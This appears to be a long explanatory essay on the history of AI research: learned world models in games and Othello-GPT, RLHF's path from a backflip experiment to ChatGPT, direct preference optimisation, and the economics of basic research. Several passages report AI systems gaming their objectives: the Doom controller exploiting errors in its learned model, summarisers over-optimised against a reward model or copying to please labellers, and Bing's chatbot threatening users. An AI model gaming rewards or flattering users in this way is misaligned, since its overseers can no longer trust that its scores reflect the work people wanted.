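At a temperature of 1.15, the controller comfortably passed the 750 steps needed to solve the task, although it had never practised in the real game. At 0.10, it scored almost perfectly in the learned model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. The monsters in that version of the model never fired, so the controller had not learned to dodge. In other early runs, it found ways of moving that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that training pushes a controller towards situations where the model is wrong, if errors there raise its score. A higher temperature adds randomness to the model, which makes such errors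 harder to exploit.

The scores inside the model were highest where the real results were worst, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by trying each controller in the real game. Even the successful model couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room. It was good enough for dodging fireballs, but would have been useless for a task that depended on counting monsters.

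Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google and the University of Toronto developed the approach further in a series of systems called Dreamer, beginning in 2019. Like the Doom agent, a Dreamer agent learns its behaviour from imagined experience, but it keeps returning to the real environment to collect new data and correct the model. This removes much of the danger in the Doom experiment, because an agent that exploits an error in the model soon collects data that reveal the error.

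DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. In the building game Minecraft, it was the first program to learn to obtain diamonds from scratch, without human recordings to imitate. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, find and smelt iron, and dig deep underground, in a landscape the game generates anew each time. The designers helped the program by rewarding it for each of twelve steps on the way to a diamond and by shortening the time it takes to break a block.

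Hafner's team also tested which training signals mattered. DreamerV3 did much worse when its model couldn't learn from reconstructing images, but only a little worse when the model couldn't learn from rewards and values. MuZero doesn't use reconstruction and relies on the reward and value signals that DreamerV3's model mostly didn't need. Both systems perform well, so we can't infer from performance alone which kind of model a system has learned.

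The successor, Dreamer 4, came out later in 2025 and learned from recordings of human players, without playing the real game during training. It obtained diamonds in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. This was a harder test of the model, because the agent could not discover its errors by playing. But Dreamer 4 relied on examples of human play, and DreamerV3's result had been notable because it was achieved without them.

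### Reading a network's internal state

The networks in the next group of cases were trained without rewards, only to predict the next item in a sequence. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Nobody labelled the reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The researchers found that one of the trained network's 4,096 units closely tracked the sentiment of the text. A simple classifier that used the network's internal state correctly labelled the sentiment of 91.8% of sentences from film reviews, against a previous best of 90.2%.

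The researchers also held the "sentiment neuron" at a high or low value while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews came out positive or negative to match. This was evidence that the unit affected which words the network produced. But the network was trained on reviews, where knowing whether the writer is pleased helps a good deal in predicting what comes next. The same method might not find a unit that tracks one concept so clearly in a network trained on other text.

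In June 2018 Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues at OpenAI published the first GPT, which learned to predict the next word in several thousand books before further training on particular tasks. In its announcement, OpenAI named the sentiment neuron as the work that had led to the approach. It also credited similar methods from Google and elsewhere, and GPT used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have developed GPT without the sentiment neuron.

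A board game makes it easier to check what a network represents, because the researcher always knows the true position. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Northeastern University trained a small GPT on such lists. The network, Othello-GPT, received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

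After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with all four openings, this copy had an error rate of 0.02%.

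Li and colleagues then used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Probes that could only add up weighted numbers misread at least 20% of squares. Slightly more complex probes misread as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% when applied to an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The predicted moves then became those that are legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game can produce.

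*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler description of what the network had learned. Neel Nanda, who was working independently at the time, and his colleagues used the network that Li and colleagues had released. They found that it represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, even the simplest probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

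Changing a disc then took only one addition to the numbers at each layer. Across 1,000 test positions, the unaltered network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the new board by an average of 2.72 moves. After the addition, the average fell to 0.10, which is strong evidence that the network uses this representation.

From about the middle of the game, however, the network often settled on the right legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal anyway. So the network tracks the board and uses the result, but it may not use it for every prediction.

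Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise at the University of Copenhagen with seven language models of different designs. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board and consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work. Their results make it unlikely that the earlier finding was a quirk of one network and support the claim that these networks track the board in ordinary games. The results do not show how the networks would cope with unfamiliar games.

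### A map of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is a weaker test of understanding than it sounds. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

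The group, from Harvard, MIT and Cornell, proposed two stricter tests. The first, compression, checks that a network allows the same continuations after two different sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. The second, distinction, checks that when two sequences lead to different situations, the network recognizes continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Both tests use only the network's outputs and look several moves ahead.

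Vafa and colleagues applied them to networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions on a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

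On compression, where a perfect score is 1, that network scored 0.10, the one trained on varied routes 0.05 and the one trained on random walks 0.50. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. A map drawn from correct journeys, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone could not explain these flaws.

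The faults had practical effects. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn the network considered least likely, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still completed 51% of its journeys with three-quarters of the turns replaced.

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, a group from Switzerland, published *World Modeling in Transformers*, which disputed the conclusion about the random-walk network. They examined the network's internal state and found what they consider a faithful map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from that state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given the state and a chosen move, a probe also predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time at intersections they had not used to build it.

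Researchers tested whether the network uses the map by changing its internal record of the taxi's location. In 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random location and 0% when they changed nothing.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of which intersection it has reached. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal state, so their representations overlap. When a journey is already long but still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Most such mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. In the failed compression tests they examined, the network correctly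 placed both taxis at the same intersection but went wrong later, during the continuation.

Artificially strengthening the correct location after every move raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the proposed explanation, although a score of 0.69 leaves a good deal unexplained.

The two groups disagree less than it first appears. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered the map if it allows exactly the journeys that the real streets allow. The random-walk network fails that behavioural test whatever is inside it. Beckmann and colleagues show that a network can have an accurate internal map but use it unreliably, and that someone who judges only by the output can confuse this problem with an inaccurate map. Their findings on the other two networks agree with the original verdict, as they could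 reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the one with varied routes.

### Planets without gravity

The taxi study tested networks on the task they had trained for, under harder conditions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks can apply what they have learned to a different task. They give the example of Kepler, who could predict where a planet would go from the shape of its orbit, and Newton, whose law of gravity could also be used to answer questions about forces.

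The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The transformer's outputs fitted a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simpler program given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

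The same study casts doubt on how much Othello networks rely on the board when they learn a new task. The researchers gave every position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves did so no more consistently than one trained from scratch. Another type of network, trained to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one.

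These findings suggest that a network can use information for one purpose without using it for another. They are consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose edits show that a network uses the board to predict moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the planetary result reflects how the original researchers chose to present the data to the network. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. The Stanford group found that it learned this only roughly, which made it hard to work out distances, let alone forces. They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

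What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly in its internal state ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). For a network given only the last two, the figures were roughly reversed. The network with the longer memory made better predictions, so a researcher choosing between them on accuracy would pick the one that had not learned Newton's law.

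It's doubtful that the short-memory network discovered gravity in any strong sense. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. A network that starts from two positions and correctly predicts the third therefore contains nearly everything needed to read off the force by simple addition and subtraction. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler version of the original task, and they acknowledge that a probe can only find a quantity that the researcher already knows to look for. Their results do show that the failure in the original study was not inherent in transformers.

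### From internal models to capability

A demonstration can establish that a system has a capability without showing what the system has learned internally. Othello-GPT can continue a game legally, and the shortest-route network can find its way across Manhattan as long as it isn't forced to take a detour. The internal model matters for whether the capability will extend to new conditions or help the system learn another task. Vafa and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in Othello. Among five types of network, those that relied more on the board when learning arbitrary labels also did better on new tasks, such as judging which colour had more discs. Five is a small number, but the detour results support the same conclusion.

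The choice of training data seems to have a large effect. Random taxi journeys produced a much better map than efficient ones, and random Othello games produced a better network than championship games. Othello-GPT trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time and failed both of Vafa and colleagues' tests, while the version trained on random games did well on both. Random play probably helps because it reaches situations that experts avoid. But the random datasets were also far larger, with 20 million Othello games against about 140,000, and 91 million taxi journeys against 2.9 million shortest routes. The varied routes still led to a poor map despite including 31 million journeys, which suggests that quantity isn't the only reason.

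Changes to the training objective can also help. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller taxi networks of the same size, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state, much as EfficientZero does. They could read 94.8% of street connections from that network and 81.9% from the other. But better maps and better driving don't always go together, since both small networks made fewer illegal journeys than the large one, whose map was about as good.

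All these networks were small and most had a single task, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to large language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tried their tests on several of these larger models, using puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often treated two equivalent sets of clues as if they allowed different seating plans. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and they may score differently.

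## How did an experiment on learning human preferences end up in commercial chatbots?

MuZero learned from scores that its games supplied, but many tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. An engineer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a slightly wrong definition might earn a high reward without doing what anyone wanted.

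Researchers at OpenAI, then still a non-profit, and DeepMind trained agents using people's judgements of the agents' behaviour instead of a goal that someone had written down. Their paper gives two motives. The first is safety, and the paper cites concerns that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values, a problem that researchers call misalignment. The second is that reinforcement learning would become useful for far more tasks if it didn't need a well-defined reward. People later disputed whether this was safety research or capabilities research, and the introduction to this first paper already contains grounds for both views.

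In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite studies of learning from human comparisons going back to 2011, and say that their method follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others in 2012 and 2014. Those earlier systems handled small problems with features that the researchers had chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues claim credit for making the approach work with large neural networks while keeping the amount of human feedback practical.

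### Turning choices into a reward

A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. They can also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of a score.

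If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With $R_1 = 2$ and $R_2 = 1$, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.31. If they pick clip 2, it is 1.31, and training changes the model more. Over many comparisons, the model learns which moments tend to appear in the clips people like, although nobody labelled individual moments.

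As with Elo ratings, only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

### The backflip and the Atari games

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot learned from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to flip, land upright and repeat. Another agent learned to run on one leg, and a third learned to keep level with the other cars in a racing game. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and had no score for measuring the results, so the evidence is a set of videos.

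To measure how well the method worked, the team also tested it on tasks that have a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough for the agent to come close to one trained on the real score. The seven Atari games were harder. The team used 5,500 human comparisons for each game, and also ran versions in which a computer always chose the clip with the higher real score.

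With these simulated choices, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning at BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up at Breakout or Space Invaders. Human choices usually worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. At Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. At the racing game Enduro, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking while the game's score did not. Each result with human choices comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the methods in any one game is uncertain.

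People also had to keep judging the agent's behavior while it learned. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons of early, clumsy play and had learned only part of the goal.

The procedure was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing for an Atari game cost about $25, and that five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that because labelling and computing already cost about the same, there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

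### Moving to text

A language model can be treated as an agent that chooses words, and a person can compare two texts as easily as two clips. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls trying this in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, one of the discoverers of the sentiment neuron, but the language models of the time were too weak for the results to look promising. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name that the method acquired.)

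In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used people's choices to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive tone and 86% when it was vivid description.

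Text brought a new difficulty. A model that only maximises a reward for cheerfulness soon produces cheerful nonsense, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text produced, $r$ is the reward model's output, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the model in training is ten times as likely as the original to produce a text, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15.

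The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The hired labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but they agreed with the researchers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, so the model learned to copy.

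Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by training the labellers carefully and answering their questions in a chat room. Labellers and researchers then agreed on 77% of pairs. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used GPT-3-style models. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explains part but not most of their advantage.

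The team also measured what happens when a model is trained too hard to maximize the reward model's score. Summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher predicted rewards went with lower human preference. The Doom controller in the previous section exploited errors in its learned version of the game in much the same way.

The research now required substantial computing and labour. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, on top of thousands of hours of labelling. Stiennon and colleagues still said their work was motivated in part by long-term concerns about misalignment, and released the comparisons for others to use.

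### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

By then OpenAI had set up a company that could take investment and was selling access to GPT-3. GPT-3 predicted how a text might continue, which was often not what customers wanted. If a customer asked for a list of ideas, it might continue with more requests.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to whatever customers asked for, producing models called InstructGPT. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to score well on the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models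 on its website.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

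People preferred the small model's answers, but it did not have more knowledge than the large one, and the training made models worse on some standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they reduced it by mixing in some of the original word-prediction training. The preference result applies to the requests that OpenAI's users typically made, as judged by about 40 contractors and a second group who had produced no training data. InstructGPT was also trained on the written answers, so the comparisons alone don't explain its lead over GPT-3. Even so, following instructions is a capability, and the method clearly improved it.

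OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

The method passed from the backflip experiment to the chatbot largely through the same people. Christiano is an author of all four papers, and he recalls that some of his team began applying the summarisation work to OpenAI's products once it seemed ready. By the tests in the first section, the purpose of the work gradually became more commercial. The 2017 experiment involved no product for sale, but with InstructGPT, OpenAI used customers' prompts to improve a product already on the market.

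### Leaving out the reward model

Reinforcement learning is the most troublesome part of RLHF, because it is unstable and the model has to keep generating text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), from a group at Stanford University, showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

The mathematics, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, begins with the penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues used. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy under that penalty is:

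$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy takes the original model's probabilities and raises those of texts with a high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

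$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so calculating it is infeasible. But the rule for predicting choices depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The rule can then predict a person's choice from the language model's own probabilities. If $\beta$ is 1 and the model in training makes answer A twice as likely as the original model did, and answer B half as likely, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8. Training adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the choices people made.

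In the paper's experiments, the simpler method controlled the tone of a text better than standard RLHF and matched or beat it at summaries and single-turn dialogue. It kept the rule for predicting choices from the backflip experiment and the penalty from 2019, but did not need reinforcement learning for these tasks. A university group was therefore able to improve on a method that had reached the market only months before.

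By 2025, human preferences were one of several sources of feedback used in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released that January, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. For more open-ended requests, it used reward models based on preferences. Leading companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much human comparisons contributed to the models of 2026.

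### Did safety research speed up capabilities?

In a 2023 post, Christiano defends his decision to work on RLHF. He writes that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and so had no interest in the harder problems that would follow, such as judging work that people can't evaluate. He argues that someone had to get the simple version working first. He accepts that RLHF made AI more useful, but argues that it mattered little commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thinks companies would have developed RLHF once they needed it.

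In a footnote he added later, Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He puts the effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress over that period, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. The commenter argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and that the free, convenient chat window let the public discover progress it had missed. He expected a chatbot trained on well-written conversations, without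 RLHF, would have had much the same effect.

Their estimates moved closer once they agreed on what they were counting. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5%. Christiano then guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks, reasoning that the new money was aimed more directly at human-level AI than most AI spending. Both are rough guesses made in conversation, and they refer to ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF accounts for only part of that effect, and the researchers who developed it early are responsible for only part of RLHF's share.

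The size of the first part depends on whether imitation works nearly as well, and the published experiments don't settle that. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to compare their method with imitation of an equal amount of high-quality human writing, but couldn't afford to collect it. The 43% in their experiment came from a model that imitated ordinary Reddit users, which makes it a weak comparison. Commenters on Christiano's post also looked for evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Some guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would suggest that the method mattered a lot for a usable product. Others thought that Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly.

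The researchers' share in this outcome depends on how soon somebody else would have done the same. There is good evidence that others were close. Ziegler and colleagues report that Florian Böhm and others were doing similar work on a smaller scale in 2019, training a summariser by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human ratings. The commenter countered that by late 2022 no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The commenter overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences that DeepMind published in September 2022. But Sparrow is hardly an independent invention either, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on language models and human feedback, had moved to DeepMind by then. It seems likely that RLHF would have arrived without the OpenAI team, but that the team brought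 its large-scale use forward by a period that nobody can measure well.

Another commenter pointed out that if others would have done the same work anyway, it deserves little of the credit for the benefits, just as it deserves little of the blame for the harm. Christiano answers that having the basic method early let safety researchers start sooner on the problems it leaves unsolved. His defence therefore depends on those researchers having used the extra time well.

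*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the London AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the excuse more generally. It argues that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it appears to, even if others would soon do similar work. It also disputes another of Christiano's arguments, that researchers should draw out the abilities of existing systems early so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture believes a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify speeding up something dangerous.

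### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used statistics to examine the wider question of whether safety and capability can be told apart. The group, led from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these it calculated a single capability score for each model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. It then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests followed their capability ranking.

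| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
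| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Tests of how well a chatbot satisfies people, which is what RLHF trains for, are therefore about as good a measure of general capability as the capability tests are. A company could raise its score on such satisfaction tests by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so progress in reducing it can't be a by-product of scale.

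These are correlations between finished models, so they don't show that research on human preferences made any model more capable. They fit the reverse explanation equally well, that people prefer the answers of more capable models. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training beat many chat-trained models on MT-Bench, which suggests that the underlying model often matters more than chat training. The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, since Ouyang and colleagues started from the same GPT-3 and changed only the training. They found a large gain in following instructions and small losses on some tests of language ability. RLHF seems to have made existing capability much easier to use and sell without adding much to what the model knew.

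## Why does anyone fund AI research with no product in view?

When OpenAI and DeepMind paid researchers to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, neither had a product that could use the result. Economists have a well-known argument that firms should seldom fund such research. Richard Nelson made it in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) sets it out more fully.

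Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing. Anyone who does buy it can copy it for others. Patents solve only part of the problem. Someone who discovers that a certain metal resists heat might be able to charge people who use the metal for that purpose. But another inventor who then tests chemically related metals has also used the discovery, and no workable patent law would make him pay. Basic research is mostly useful for other people's research, so Arrow expected firms to neglect it more than any other kind.

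Suppose a project would cost a firm 10 and be worth 30 to society, but the firm could capture only 6 of that value. The other 24 would go to rivals, customers and later researchers. Society would gain 20 after costs, but the firm would lose 4, so it doesn't fund the project. The firm could try to capture more by keeping the result secret, but then fewer people would use it and society's benefit would fall below 30.

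Risk further discourages investment in research. Arrow points out that insuring researchers against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed, much as generous fire insurance encourages carelessness. The best substitute he found was a large corporation, which can act as its own insurer because it runs many projects, each small compared with its income.

### What a firm gets back

Firms do pay for basic research, so the 6 must leave something out. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm needs to do its own research to understand and use other people's. Across 1,302 business units, they found that R&D spending was higher where progress depended on basic science, which is harder for outsiders to pick up than applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, spending even rose as it became easier for rivals to copy results, although this finding narrowly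 missed statistical significance under one method. The study measured R&D as a whole, so its explanation of why firms fund basic research is an inference.

Nathan Rosenberg also addressed this question in 1990. AcaWiki's summary of his paper, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, lists several of his answers. Taking part in a research community is often the best way to keep up with it. Some firms make basic discoveries by accident while working on practical problems, and some use research to convince buyers of their competence.

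Research can also make scientists cheaper to hire. Comparing different people can hide this effect, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, working paper 1999, journal article 2004) instead compared job offers made to the same person, using 166 offers to 66 biologists. Employers who let their scientists publish offered about 25% less. But more than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so the figure depends on roughly a dozen that didn't, and AI researchers may differ from biologists.

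Finally, research can give a firm an option, meaning the chance to develop a product later without any duty to do so. Suppose the project has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a product worth 30, which would cost another 10 to develop. The firm spends that 10 only if the research succeeds, so the option is worth:

$$0.1 \times (30 - 10) = 2$$

If the firm had to commit to development in advance, it would expect to lose 7.

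The table adds these benefits to the example. Salaries are assumed to make up 4 of the project's cost of 10, so reducing them by a quarter saves 1. The other new values are invented for illustration.

| | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | 6 | 6 |
| Loss from rivals using the result | −1 | 0 |
| Lower salaries | 1 | 0 |
| Ability to use outside research | 2 | 2 |
| Prestige with customers and recruits | 1 | 0 |
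| Option on a later product | 2 | 2 |
| Total benefit | 11 | 10 |
| Cost | 10 | 10 |

The firm now makes a profit of 1 if it publishes and breaks even if it doesn't, so a small fall in any of these benefits would end the project. The direct benefit also depends on the firm. Nelson argued in 1959 that a firm with many lines of business does more basic research because it is more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. This fits Alphabet, which already had a video service when DeepMind looked for a practical use for MuZero.

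### Credit, curiosity and contests

University scientists have a different reward, which Stern describes as priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. Coming second earns little, so scientists race to publish and claim few property rights over what they find. The system works only if they value recognition for its own sake, because the pay is modest and the largest honours come late in a career. Universities can also spread the cost of research because the same people teach. Arrow calls this combination of research and teaching "something of a lucky accident".

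Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, thinks he and Arrow relied too much on market failure as an explanation. Saying that firms do basic research badly does not explain how universities came to do it, or what universities are good at. He also no longer holds that basic researchers take no interest in practical uses, and he places computer science among the fields whose researchers seek deep understanding with practical problems in mind. A good deal of university AI research therefore has a practical use in view, though no product, as the Air Force's support for early reinforcement learning suggests.

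Public funders support AI research partly to help industry. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies report on American support for computing research, justifies open research mainly by the help it gives to firms' own R&D. Funding for academic AI is small by the standards of AI companies. The United States National Science Foundation (NSF) typically gives each of its AI research institutes about $20 million over five years. In 2025 it committed $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build fully open models for scientists, and the chip maker Nvidia added $77 million. Nvidia gains from almost any research that raises demand for chips, so it captures a larger share of the benefit than most donors would.

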